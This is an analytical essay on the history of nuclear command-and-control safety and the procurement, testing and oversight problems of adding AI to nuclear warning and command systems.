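In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, Sagan writes that civilian rulers who badly fear a coup will design defense policy to protect their regime and promote officers for loyalty rather than competence. This fear may lead to tight control of warheads, but it may also put less capable people in charge of them. Sagan recommended a milder form of this control, in which countries keep a few weapons, store their components away from the missiles and planes, and let civilian organizations hold the warheads.

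American presidents mostly trusted their officers' loyalty, but one general who had reported to Thomas Power, LeMay's successor at Strategic Air Command, later said he used to worry that Power was not stable. He also thought Power had the means to launch the force. If presidents had shared that fear, they might have wanted coded locks on American bombers as urgently as on the bombs in Germany.

The Soviet Union later did more to ensure that its missiles would always launch when needed. In 1985 it completed Perimeter, a network of sensors and computers that could lead to a launch even after the leaders were dead. Once activated, the system would order missiles fired if it detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and couldn't reach the leadership. According to Common Dreams, it could have let junior officers launch without oversight. But Perimeter may have appealed to Soviet leaders partly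 because it didn't require them to give powerful generals standing authority to launch, which Eisenhower had done.

### Need, money and independence

None of these cases proves that readiness won because its failures were easier to count. The people involved usually gave other reasons, some of them good.

Real strategic need explains much of why leaders chose readiness over safety. Eisenhower worried about someone doing "something foolish down the chain of command", but he delegated nuclear authority, with great reluctance, because he thought the alternatives were worse. At a National Security Council meeting in 1975, the head of the arms control agency, Fred Ikle, called a policy of launching on warning dangerous and "accident prone". According to the National Security Archive, Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials preferred to keep the Soviets guessing about whether the United States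 had such a policy. They had heard about the danger but thought the uncertainty was useful for deterrence.

Strategic Air Command also knew about some dangers in detail, and people there could plainly imagine an accidental launch. Blair quotes a 1962 Minuteman manual that warned about a particular alarm. It meant that about half the conditions for a launch had been met and that one more error could start a countdown. Crews could hold this off for roughly two hours and forty minutes. If that failed, the remaining plan was to park a truck on the silo lid and hope it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened.

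Cost explains the resistance to refits better than the resistance to locks. The Air Force said it would rather buy new weapons than refit existing ones, and it accepted outside codes for Minuteman when they let it employ fewer crews. But the effect of cost is hard to separate from how easily the benefits can be measured. A budget officer can compare the price of a refit with the price of a new missile, but not the accidents that each would prevent. If the benefits of both had been equally easy to measure, the Air Force might have chosen the refit at the same price.

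Readiness projects can also lose out. In November 1963 McNamara proposed a command center 3,500 feet below the Pentagon, meant to survive several direct hits by enormous bombs. Nobody built it, partly because the Joint Chiefs thought it too small. Its value would have appeared only in a nuclear war, so it was as hard to demonstrate as the value of a safety device. This is only one case, but it fits the idea that projects with hard-to-measure benefits lose out, whether they serve readiness or safety.

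The services' wish for independence may be the best rival explanation for the dispute over coded locks. Sagan argues that a military service may act quite rationally to protect its own power, size and autonomy, even when this harms the nation. While the Air Force and the Navy were resisting the locks, the military adopted the two-person rule and a program to screen out people with psychological or drug problems. Nobody could count the unauthorized launches that these measures prevented, so poor visibility can't explain why the services accepted them and refused the locks. The difference is that officers ran the screening and the two-person rule themselves, while coded locks gave Washington final control over the weapons' use.

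Strategic need would produce the same pattern, though, because neither the screening nor the two-person rule depends on a message that might not get through. The Navy's later arrangement for Trident submarines suggests that need was at least part of the reason. One safe on board holds the launch keys, a second safe holds the combination to the first, and the combination to the second must come by radio. If Washington is destroyed and no message arrives, the crew can cut the safes open with a blowtorch. This slows an unauthorized launch without preventing a valid one, and a service that cared only about its independence would have had less reason to accept it.

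The day after the Thule crash comes closest to isolating the effect of visibility. The danger had become easier to see, but the Soviet threat, the cost of the flights and the Air Force's wish to keep them had not changed. Cheney's decision in June 1990 is a less clear example because the Soviet threat was shrinking at the time. In both cases the visible danger seems to explain when the decision changed, but it does much less to explain why the services had resisted.

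## What are AI systems for nuclear forces being bought to do?

American commanders have talked publicly about what AI might do for nuclear forces, but the public knows very little about what they are buying. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate" decision-making, and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority (quoted in Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems.

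Some officers had already said they wanted to. Major General Ty Neuman, who ran plans and requirements at Air Force Global Strike Command, told a 2025 symposium that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). Shanahan may have meant that nobody had approved such a plan. None of the officers TWZ quotes named a product, a price or a delivery date, so their remarks are better evidence of what they want than of what anyone has bought.

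### What officers want

Cotton wanted AI to speed up planning. He told a Washington think tank in November 2024 that if the president asked for something new, he would need a couple of hours to come back with a way to do it, and that he would much rather come back in a couple of minutes with some options. He also wanted AI to speed up intelligence work and track the status of his own forces. Faster planning would matter less for a launch under attack, because Strategic Command already keeps a library of prepared strikes for that.

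Neuman's example was the delivery of orders. He wanted AI to find the fastest and most secure path from the president to the crews when signals are going in a hundred directions and an enemy may have compromised some of them. A human operator, he said, couldn't work out which path was safe. But because AI is only as good as its data, he also wanted a human in the loop, whose job he thought would be to make sure the transmitted data was exactly right. Someone who can't tell which path is safe can't check the AI's choice, but they could still check the message, and the crews would authenticate it on receipt. A bad choice of path is therefore more likely to delay or expose a valid order than to get a false one accepted.

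Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using past data to predict equipment faults and plan upgrades. She also thought AI could find trends in cybersecurity and show what adversaries were doing.

Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said in August 2026 that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while it modernized its nuclear forces and NC3 (Salem, 2026, *STRATCOM*). He listed AI as a separate item, so he didn't confirm that it would go into NC3. In other remarks, he talked more about whether commanders can trust their information. He wanted to protect the integrity of the information behind military decisions and to coordinate autonomous systems with human control (GovCIO Media, *Stratcom Commander*). He also thought controlling information might become as important in war as controlling territory (Breaking Defense, 2026, *‘No such thing as a regional conflict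 anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says*).

Other nuclear-armed states have mostly made promises about human control. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States pledged in a United Nations working paper to keep humans in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan points out that the pledge doesn't mention AI. President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or executing a launch. Their agreement isn't binding, and it doesn't cover "informing", so it would let software shape the warning a leader sees. Russia joined neither statement. The Soviet Union was willing to automate part of its retaliation, as its Perimeter system shows, but none of this reveals what Russia, China, Britain or France is buying today.

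### Ten proposed uses

In Section 1638 of the FY2025 National Defense Authorization Act, the U.S. Congress saw opportunities to use AI to secure communications and early warning networks and to model how weapons work. Shanahan expects AI to be very useful for weapon safety and security, with little risk. Herbert Lin, a scholar of cyber policy at Stanford, has suggested using it to screen personnel and control access. The table below also includes two uses that Hays discusses.

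| Use | Proposed by | Benefit claimed | What it serves | Can anyone measure the benefit in peacetime? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing strike options | Cotton | Minutes instead of hours | Positive control | Yes, by timing exercises |
| Tracking the status of US forces | Cotton | Less staff time | Positive control | Yes |
| Routing orders | Neuman | A faster, more secure path to the crews | Mainly positive control | Speed, yes; security, only in part |
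| Predicting equipment faults | Rose | Fewer surprise outages | Mainly positive control | Yes, by counting outages |
| Combining sensor data for warning | Hays | A clearer picture of a possible attack | Positive control, and prevention of mistaken use | False alarms, yes; missed attacks, no |
| Defending networks | Rose, U.S. Congress | Earlier notice of intruders | Both | Only against staged or detected attacks |
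| Modeling weapons and improving their safety | U.S. Congress, Shanahan | Weapons that work and don't go off by accident | Both | In part, by testing components |
| Finding anomalies in orders and weapon status | Hays | Earlier notice of something suspicious | Mainly negative control | Only with staged anomalies |
| Screening personnel | Lin | Fewer unreliable people near weapons | Negative control | Nobody can count the acts it prevents |
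| Controlling access | Lin | Fewer unauthorized people near weapons | Negative control | Against staged intruders, yes |

Five of the ten uses mainly serve positive control, which means helping a valid order succeed. Three mainly serve negative control, which means stopping an invalid one, and two serve both. The list from the officers, Cotton, Neuman and Rose, favors readiness more strongly, with four of its five uses serving positive control and one serving both. All three uses that mainly serve negative control come from outside analysts.

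A few speeches are a biased sample, though. Officers who run communications networks will talk about delivering messages, and an audience of contractors wants to hear about things it could sell. An officer also has good reason not to tell a conference how the military would catch a disloyal launch crew. The table's categories are also rough, because it counts predicting faults as a readiness use, but the bad circuit card in Wyoming in 2010 may also have left crews unable to detect or cancel an unauthorized launch.

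The officers often talked about safety, but as a limit on what AI may do. They repeatedly promised that a human would decide whether to launch. A firm prohibition may protect negative control better than clever software would, so the officers aren't necessarily neglecting it.

Personnel screening shows why a commander might hesitate to use AI for negative control. Suppose one in 10,000 people with access to nuclear weapons will try to misuse them, and a program flags 90 percent of such people but also 1 percent of everyone else. In a force of 10,000, it would flag about 100 loyal people and have a 90 percent chance of flagging the dangerous one. The commander would soon notice that he was short 100 crew members, but he would probably never find out if the program had prevented an unauthorized launch.

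### The buyers' case

NC3 is decades old, and engineers have modernized it piecemeal. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024), Cotton thought NC3 needed AI because of growing threats, an overwhelming flow of sensor data and worries about cybersecurity. Old equipment is harder to repair, and staff who can't read all their data may miss something important, though age alone doesn't prove the network is failing, and General Hyten thought its age protected it from hackers.

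NC3 has also had trouble competing for attention with new bombers and missiles. Heather Penney, of the Air & Space Forces Association's Mitchell Institute, said people take it for granted because it is "largely invisible", consisting mostly of cables, computers and links. So poor visibility can hurt readiness too, and an officer who asks for money for NC3 may be responding to real neglect.

Warning time is also short. Suppose warheads will land 15 minutes after a satellite detects the launch, and officers need nine of those minutes to assess the warning and prepare options, leaving the president six. If AI cuts the officers' work to four minutes, he has eleven. Cotton calls this kind of gain "decision space". The president could use the extra five minutes to wait for better evidence, which would make mistaken use less likely. But his advisers could also press him to decide five minutes earlier,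 on weaker evidence. Officers can measure the time saved in an exercise, but they can't learn from it how a frightened president would use that time.

Software also can't make some evidence arrive any sooner. A ground radar can't confirm a satellite's warning until the missile has risen above the radar's horizon. If AI had brought the president into the discussion within the first minute of the November 1979 alarm, he would have had the alarm without the reassurance that came a few minutes later, when no satellite had confirmed it.

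The best argument for AI in warning systems is that better information could prevent the mistaken use of nuclear weapons, and the false alarms of June 1980 give it some support. Officers dismissed the first alarm partly because different screens showed contradictory information. A program could have detected those contradictions within a second, and it might have identified the fault immediately when it recurred.

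But AI could also make a false warning more convincing. Shanahan worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, especially under stress and time pressure. The faulty chip in 1980 produced obvious nonsense, but a system that combines many sources into one high-confidence assessment might hide the kind of contradictions that revealed the error then. Cotton accepted that such dangers exist and called for research into cascading effects, unexpected behavior and the indirect influence of AI on nuclear decisions.

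### Automated retaliation

The most extreme use of AI would be to let a machine retaliate by itself, which in theory could prevent both deliberate attacks and mistaken launches. Suppose an enemy believes that a surprise attack on Washington has a 40 percent chance of preventing retaliation, because the president might die before giving an order. If a computer would launch automatically once it detected nuclear explosions on American soil, that chance might fall to 5 percent, and the enemy would have much less to gain from attacking. The president would also have less reason to act on a doubtful warning, since retaliation would follow even if he waited and was killed.

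But the machine could launch by mistake. If it cut the chance of a nuclear attack from one in 1,000 a year to one in 2,000, it would prevent one attack every 2,000 years on average. If it also launched by mistake more than once in that time on average, it would start more nuclear wars than it prevented. A country would have to run it for about 6,000 years without a mistaken launch to show from its operating record alone, with 95 percent confidence, that its error rate was below that level.

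The benefit of automation also depends on how vulnerable a country's forces and leaders are. The United States has missile submarines that are very hard to find, so it would gain less than a country whose weapons an enemy could destroy in one strike. Shanahan adds that merely believing a rival is reducing human control could be destabilizing. He thinks the risks of much faster decisions or less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits.

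American officials reject the idea outright. Cotton said that Strategic Command did not have, and never would have, a WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who was responsible for nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, said the president would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. But TWZ summarized the officers' general position on AI in NC3 as keeping humans "in or at least on the loop". A human in the loop has to act before anything happens, whereas a machine with a human on the loop goes ahead unless that person stops it, and someone who is distracted or trusts the machine too much could step in too late.

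### From a wish to a contract

Before the military can buy any of this, somebody has to turn the wish into something a contractor can deliver. Neuman's routing system might go through four steps, with invented numbers:

1. Requirement. An office writes down what the system must do, such as getting the president's order to the crews faster than the present network does.
2. Performance threshold. Officials choose a minimum. At least 99 orders in 100 must arrive within 60 seconds, and the system must be available 99 percent of the time, which allows about 88 hours of outages a year.
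3. Acceptance test. Testers send 300 messages. If none is late, they can be 95 percent confident that the system meets the 99 percent standard for delivery. They check availability against a log of outages.
4. Contract reward. The government pays when the system passes, and adds a bonus of $1 million for every second below 60.

Requirements such as "faster" and "available 99 percent of the time" pass easily through all four steps. "Never contributes to an unauthorized launch" is also a good requirement, and officials could set the threshold at zero. But no acceptance test could run long enough to distinguish a system that would contribute to such a launch once in a thousand years from one that never would. Both systems would pass, and both contractors would collect any bonus the contract paid for a clean record.

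The bonus for speed could also make the system less safe. Suppose the contractor's engineers think of an extra check for forged orders that takes five seconds. Including it would cost the company $5 million in bonuses. The company will probably leave it out unless the contract requires it, even if everyone involved wants a safe system.

A buyer can partly solve this problem by turning "never" into rules that an inspector can check. The contract could forbid any connection between the routing software and the launch circuits, or require a person to authenticate every order. These rules work better against a machine that launches a weapon by itself than against one that contributes to a launch by misleading people, for example by marking a forged order as genuine. Shanahan expects a similar difficulty with AI agents, programs that act on their own across several systems. He thinks it will be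 far harder to enforce what they must not do than to direct them towards a task.

Mistakes in setting requirements could last a long time. Correll said the decisions the Pentagon is now making about requirements, timelines and resources will serve the country for the next 50 to 70 years. Software is easier to replace than a submarine, but a communications network built without room for an extra check may be expensive to change later.

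### The Pentagon's demand for speed

The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, has made speed a general rule for buying AI. In a strategy signed on 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered the department's AI office to measure and report every month how quickly its leading projects deploy their systems. New commercial models must reach the troops within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for future purchases. It is easy to check whether a supplier has met this criterion, because it depends only on dates. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for military program managers, calls the strategy an unambiguous mandate for wartime speed.

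Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to fast deployment. He set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks". The department therefore counts a testing delay as a risk in itself, and the delay is much easier to measure than the accident the test might have prevented.

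He also wanted to base future funding mainly on how much people use an AI system and how much it affects their mission. A program that prepares strike options would do well by this standard, because staff would use it in every exercise. A program that checks for forged launch orders might do poorly, because it might not find a real one in fifty years.

Hegseth doesn't mention nuclear weapons in the public text of the strategy. The closest he comes is a project to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", and he doesn't say whether this includes nuclear deterrence. The strategy also has a classified annex, which may cover nuclear systems.

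Hegseth didn't publicly exempt nuclear forces either. He told every combatant command, which includes Strategic Command, to name an officer in charge of AI integration and to choose at least three AI projects to speed up. Strategic Command could meet that order with projects that have nothing to do with launching weapons. It is unclear whether the board's power to waive requirements extends to the four nuclear surety standards in the Pentagon's manual, though it would be surprising if anyone tried to waive them. A more likely problem is that habits from ordinary software development spread to nuclear systems. Hegseth praised rapid iteration "where failure accelerates learning", which suits software that can be updated soon after it fails. Nuclear forces can learn from late messages this way, but they can't let an unauthorized launch happen in order to learn from it.

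### What the law requires

Congress has set some limits, mostly in general terms. In section 1638 it declared that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, whether through the way weapons function, the validation of messages from command authorities, or the principle that people must take "positive" actions to carry out the president's decision. "Positive" means that a person has to act, so a weapon that launched unless somebody intervened would violate the policy. But the section is a statement of policy, and in it Congress set no threshold, ordered no test and gave no office the job of checking.

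The defense act for fiscal year 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Many aim to speed up adoption, others require standards and policies, and one creates a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials.

Congress was far more specific about missiles and bombers in the same act. FAS's *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* (2025) reports that the act permanently requires at least 400 deployed land-based missiles, sets a September 2032 deadline for the Navy's first new nuclear cruise missiles, and demands progress on the B-21 bomber in six-month steps. FAS lists no provision on AI in nuclear forces, though it covered only the provisions it thought notable. An auditor can check the missile requirement by counting missiles, but has no comparable count to show whether AI has compromised a safeguard.

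Congress may adopt stronger rules. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the next defense act that would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft would also create a repository of AI failures and near misses. The committee didn't adopt a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill (U.S. Senate, 2026, *S. 4656*). The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress was still negotiating the final act in late November (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*).

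A binding ban would matter more now because Hegseth has ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Under such a contract, a supplier can't prohibit uses that the law allows, so any further limits have to come from Congress, the president or the Pentagon. Liang reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic after it refused to drop safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

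Even the Senate's ban would do little to prevent mistaken use. A president who ordered retaliation because an AI system had misread a satellite image would still have made the decision himself. The House draft might help more, because it calls for guidelines on AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. But the Pentagon would write those guidelines, and it would have to decide how to tell whether a system had influenced a president too much.

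## What can tests of a nuclear AI system show?

Suppose a contractor delivers an AI program to help the officers who judge missile warnings. It combines readings from satellites, radars and other sources, and estimates the probability that an attack is under way. Hays discusses software that would do this job. Before relying on the program, the military will want to test it, most likely in an exercise with simulated attacks.

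An exercise can quickly show whether the program detects attacks. The program could also fail by helping to convince a president that an attack is happening when it isn't, which could lead to mistaken use of nuclear weapons. An exercise will show much less about this failure unless someone designs it to.

| What testers want to know | How they could find out | Does an ordinary exercise cover it? |
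|---|---|---|
| Does the program detect attacks? | Simulate attacks and count the detections | Yes |
| How many seconds does it save? | Time the officers with and without it | Yes |
| How often is it down? | Keep a log of outages | Yes |
| Does it raise false alarms for familiar reasons? | Replay recordings of harmless launches and natural events | Only if someone adds the recordings |
| Does it raise false alarms for unfamiliar reasons? | Ask people who didn't build it to invent strange faults | Only if someone pays for this |
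| Can an enemy fool it? | Have a team forge sensor data | Only if someone sets up such a team |
| Do officers still check its answers? | Plant wrong answers and count how many they catch | Only if someone plants them |

Unfamiliar faults are the hardest to test for. A tester could have anticipated the false alarms of June 1980 only by imagining a chip that changed zeros to 2s in a routine test message. The contractor also has little reason to suggest the last four tests, because they cost money and might make the product look worse.

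### From 99.9 percent to 0.1 percent

Suppose the program detects 99.9 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless events. Testers give it 1,000 simulated attacks and 1,000 harmless events. It raises 999 correct alarms and 1 false alarm, so 99.9 percent of its alarms are correct.

Now suppose that in service only one event in a million is an attack. A billion events would include 1,000 attacks, and the program would detect 999 of them. But it would also flag about a million harmless events. Only about 0.1 percent of its alarms would be for real attacks, even though its error rates were the same as in the test.

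Over 18 months in 1979 and 1980, American officers held 3,850 missile display conferences, and none concerned an attack on the United States. A program that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of those events would have raised about four false alarms. Four warnings reached a threat assessment in that period, so the program might have done no better than the officers.

If one event in a million is an attack, the program could flag only about one harmless event in a million for half of its alarms to be right. To show a rate that low, testers would need three million harmless events without a false alarm, by the 3/n rule. Collecting that many would take more than 1,100 years at the 1979–80 pace. Replaying old recordings would be faster, but they contain only the kinds of harmless event that have already happened.

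The mix of cases in a test can also affect which version of the program the military buys. Suppose a more cautious version detects only 99 percent of attacks but flags just 0.001 percent of harmless events. In the test with 2,000 cases, the original version makes about two mistakes and the cautious one about ten, so the original scores better. Over a million harmless events in service, the original would raise 1,000 false alarms and the cautious version ten. The original might still be the better choice if missing an attack is bad enough, but the military can't judge that from the total number of mistakes in the test.

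Testers have good reasons to fill exercises with attacks. They can't measure detection without them, crews need the practice, and an exercise with attacks at their real frequency would almost certainly have none. According to Hayes, Strategic Command's rules for realistic testing call for reproducing the timeline "from execution order to weapon release", which starts after someone has decided to use the weapon. That makes sense for testing a missile, but a warning program is used before that decision.

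Testers can correct for this without removing the attacks from the test. They can report the two error rates separately and calculate what share of alarms would be right at several assumed rates of attack. If one event in a thousand were an attack, as is conceivable in a severe crisis, about half of the original version's alarms would be right. Nobody knows the true rate, but officers would at least see how much the reliability of an alarm depends on it.

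### A realistic tape looks like an attack

Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI program that combined all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack. The alarm came from a training tape, and a realistic tape, by definition, supplies the same data that the sensors would supply in a real attack. Someone had to look beyond that data to recognize the warning as false.

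The 1979 case fits Lin's argument only partly. Officers doubted the warning because no satellite had confirmed it, so the simulation had apparently changed the displays but not the satellites' own reports. A program connected directly to the satellites could have noticed the mismatch, but one that received the same processed data as the displays could not. Lin's general point is stronger than this example, because if a simulation reproduces everything a program receives, the program cannot tell it from an attack, however well its makers trained it.

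In that situation, the sensor data doesn't change the odds. If simulations leak into the live system once every 20 years and real attacks come once every 1,000 years, the odds are 50 to 1 that a perfect picture of an attack is a leaked simulation. An officer who knows that engineers are testing software that morning has even more reason for doubt.

Testers mark the program right when it calls a simulated attack an attack, but that answer would be wrong if the simulation leaked into the live system. A perfect score on realistic simulated attacks is therefore also evidence that the program would mistake a leaked exercise for a real attack.

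Testing for this requires changing something outside the sensor data. Testers could run the same simulated attack twice, and the second time give the program a schedule showing that engineers are running a simulation on a connected computer. The program should then output a warning that the sensor data can't show whether the attack is real and that someone should call the satellite's ground station. But an enemy who could forge the schedule could use it to hide a real attack, so testers would also need to simulate a real attack accompanied by a forged schedule.

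The military could instead leave the outside checks to people, but those people would need information that hasn't come through the program. Lin describes an automated chain that runs from the sensors to a confident recommendation for the leader. A human is still formally "in the loop", but can judge the recommendation only by what the program supplied.

Lin lists several signs that a use of AI is less risky, including that mistakes have minor consequences, that people have time to review the output, and that they can compare it with a clear ground truth. Predicting equipment faults does well on all three, since a mechanic can inspect the part. The warning program's mistakes could have severe consequences, and people have little time to review its output. They can confirm a false alarm within about half an hour, when no warheads have landed, but a missed attack becomes clear too late for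 the information to be of use.

### Do people catch the program's mistakes?

The best evidence on how future officers handle wrong advice comes from an experiment in identifying aircraft. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets judged from the wing and tail shapes in pictures whether each plane belonged to their own side or the enemy.

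Each cadet did five practice rounds and then ten scored rounds. In the scored rounds, the cadet had seven or ten seconds for each picture, and some of the plane's features were partly or fully hidden. After the cadet answered, an AI program or a human analyst in most rounds suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could keep or change the first answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

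They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the plane to check the answer themselves:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
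| Rejected right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These are shares of all the rounds, including those in which a given mistake was impossible. The researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The adjustment matters because people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The public's practice score was only 52 percent, barely better than guessing, while the cadets' was 77 percent.

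The 44 percent probably overstates how much the cadets distrusted the AI. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had it, close to the 516 in the results. The 516 therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who kept that answer wasn't rejecting the AI's advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may keep their first answer simply because they are confident in it.

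Distrust of a system can still be deadly. When USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, they write, its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it. Officers could make the same kind of mistake if they rejected a warning program's correct classification of an event as harmless.

The results are encouraging for the military, but they don't transfer easily to nuclear warning. The cadets were volunteers doing a short survey for a little course credit, and the comparison group had answered three years earlier. The study also couldn't test whether people fail to act when a program stays silent. With a warning program, that would mean missing an attack that the program had also missed.

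An even bigger difference is that the advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time. A warning program that had passed its tests would be right about nearly every event, most of them harmless, and officers might work with it for years before it made a serious mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate. Testers would have to plant wrong answers in the officers' ordinary work during a quiet year to find out whether they still check the program's answers after it. An afternoon's exercise would probably make officers look more careful than they are, because everyone in it expects trouble.

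The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been tested extensively. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible if the testing was good. But if the warning program's reputation came from exercises full of attacks, the same habit would make officers more likely to believe its false alarms.

### Checking that software does nothing else

The US Air Force already tests software for ways it could contribute to an unauthorized launch. The rules for this test, called Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, appear in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022). *Unauthorized Launch, Threat Mitigation, and Launch Action Studies* (2019), a separate Air Force instruction, covers broader studies of unauthorized launch. So the Air Force does more for negative control than its launch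 scores reflect.

Ordinary testers check that software does what it should, and a cross-check team must also verify that it does nothing else. The officials in charge of a weapon system trace the path of every "critical signal", such as a command to arm or launch, between the person who sends it and the weapon that receives it. The team looks for any way the software could produce such a signal without that person, whether by mistake or through sabotage.

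The Air Force takes great care to keep the team independent:

- The team can't belong to the same company as the developers. If both are in government, they can't share a manager below the head of a major command or agency.
- Team members may not tell the developers how they test. They can't join the development program for at least three years after they leave the team.
- The team gets its own copies of the software tools instead of relying on the developers' copies.
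- At the end, the team rebuilds the program from its source code and compares the result, bit by bit, with what the developers delivered.

The Air Force treats a launch signal that fails to get through as a reliability problem, but a signal that isn't canceled after the operator withdraws it as a safety problem. It also claims that none of its software rules will make a weapon less reliable, which seems too optimistic. For example, it suggests a small device that shuts down critical functions when the main processor stops sending a "keep alive" message. If that device shut them down by mistake, it could block a valid order.

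Cross-check analysis suits code that people can read. Suppose a launch program sends its signal only if ten yes-or-no conditions are all met. The team can read that rule and test all 1,024 combinations of answers. Now suppose a program takes as input a satellite image of 100 by 100 pixels, each with 256 levels of brightness. The number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits, so nobody could test them all. If the code raised an alarm only when more than 50 pixels exceeded a certain brightness, the team could still work out from that rule what the program would do with any image. A learned model usually has no such rule for the team to read.

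The Air Force requires all source code, even code written by another program, to be "intelligible and easily audited". The source code that runs a learned model may be short and clear, but the model's behavior depends on a huge set of numbers produced by training. Lin notes that people generally can't turn those numbers into rules they understand. The bit-by-bit comparison would still prove that the installed model is the one the team tested, but it wouldn't rule out that a strange image could make the model report an attack, or that someone had tampered with the training data to create such a weakness.

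The Air Force also bans software that can change its own instructions. A model that stays fixed after training could probably satisfy that rule, but one that kept learning in service would defeat the rule's purpose, because the model in use would no longer be the one the team had checked.

The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* draws the strictest conclusion, that nuclear command software must exclude "unassurable technologies like AI". This seems right for software that carries launch orders, at least until someone finds a way to check a model as thoroughly as code. In other command software, engineers could put a small, readable program between the learned model and the launch equipment, and a cross-check team could verify that this program never passes on a launch command from the model.

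None of this would prevent mistaken use. In the Air Force's analysis, critical signals start from "human intent", meaning the action of an authorized person. A cross-check team could therefore find nothing wrong with software that carried a president's order, even if the order was based on a false warning.

Warning software may not need this analysis. The rules cover software that handles data to target, arm, launch, authorize or monitor the use of a nuclear weapon, and warning isn't on the list. The Air Force also exempts aircraft mission-planning software from safety certification, because the operator establishes intent by entering the targets. The Air Force's safety office decides which rules apply. It could exempt a warning program on similar grounds, since the president makes the decision to use nuclear weapons, or it could require the analysis.

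The details of these rules may change. *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* (Segura, U.S. Air Force, 2025) reports that the Air Force brought together more than 80 experts in June 2025 to rewrite them and expected to publish a new edition later that year. Colonel Andrew Lazar, who led the office responsible, promised to help weapon programs meet the standards "without slowing you down". That doesn't have to mean weaker checks, but an independent team needs time to rebuild software and look for sabotage.

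### New measures for AI

Hayes thinks Strategic Command's testing rules suit a fairly static system run by people. For AI in nuclear command, he proposes measuring how accurately a program detects things, how often it raises false alarms and misses real events, how well it performs on inputs designed to fool it, and the timing of its interaction with people.

He also wants measures for the network around the program, including how reliably it verifies that messages are genuine and unaltered and how well backup routes take over when others fail. Strategic Command would estimate the crews' reliability separately for different stages of a cyberattack and look for shared faults that could disable missiles, submarines and bombers together.

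Hayes's list covers missed attacks, false alarms and forged inputs, so it is more balanced than a count of detected attacks. Its weakest item is the time people take to interact with the AI, because an officer who accepted every answer immediately would score well. The military would learn more by also counting how many planted mistakes each officer caught.

A false-alarm rate also goes out of date. Hayes points out that communications equipment changes faster than the weapons it serves, so older test results may describe a system that no longer exists. The warning program would have the same problem whenever a new satellite changed its data or the contractor retrained it. At the 1979–80 pace, testers would need about 14 months without a false alarm to show that the rate was below 0.1 percent, and they would have to start again after a major change.

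If nuclear forces followed the Department of War's 30-day deadline for deploying new commercial models, testers would see only about 210 harmless events in that time. Even with no false alarms, they could show only that the program wrongly flags fewer than about 1.4 percent of such events. They could test many more cases by replaying recordings, but none would exist for a new satellite.

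## What does an AI learn when the failure it must avoid is missing from its training?

A learned model gets its behavior from its training. If a failure never occurs during training, a penalty for it won't change the model, however large the penalty is.

### A penalty multiplied by zero

Engineers often train a model on recorded events labeled with the right answers, such as sensor readings marked "attack" or "harmless". The model is a large set of adjustable numbers that turns a reading into an answer. A formula called the loss measures how wrong each answer is, and a computer shifts every number slightly to reduce the loss. The computer repeats this millions of times.

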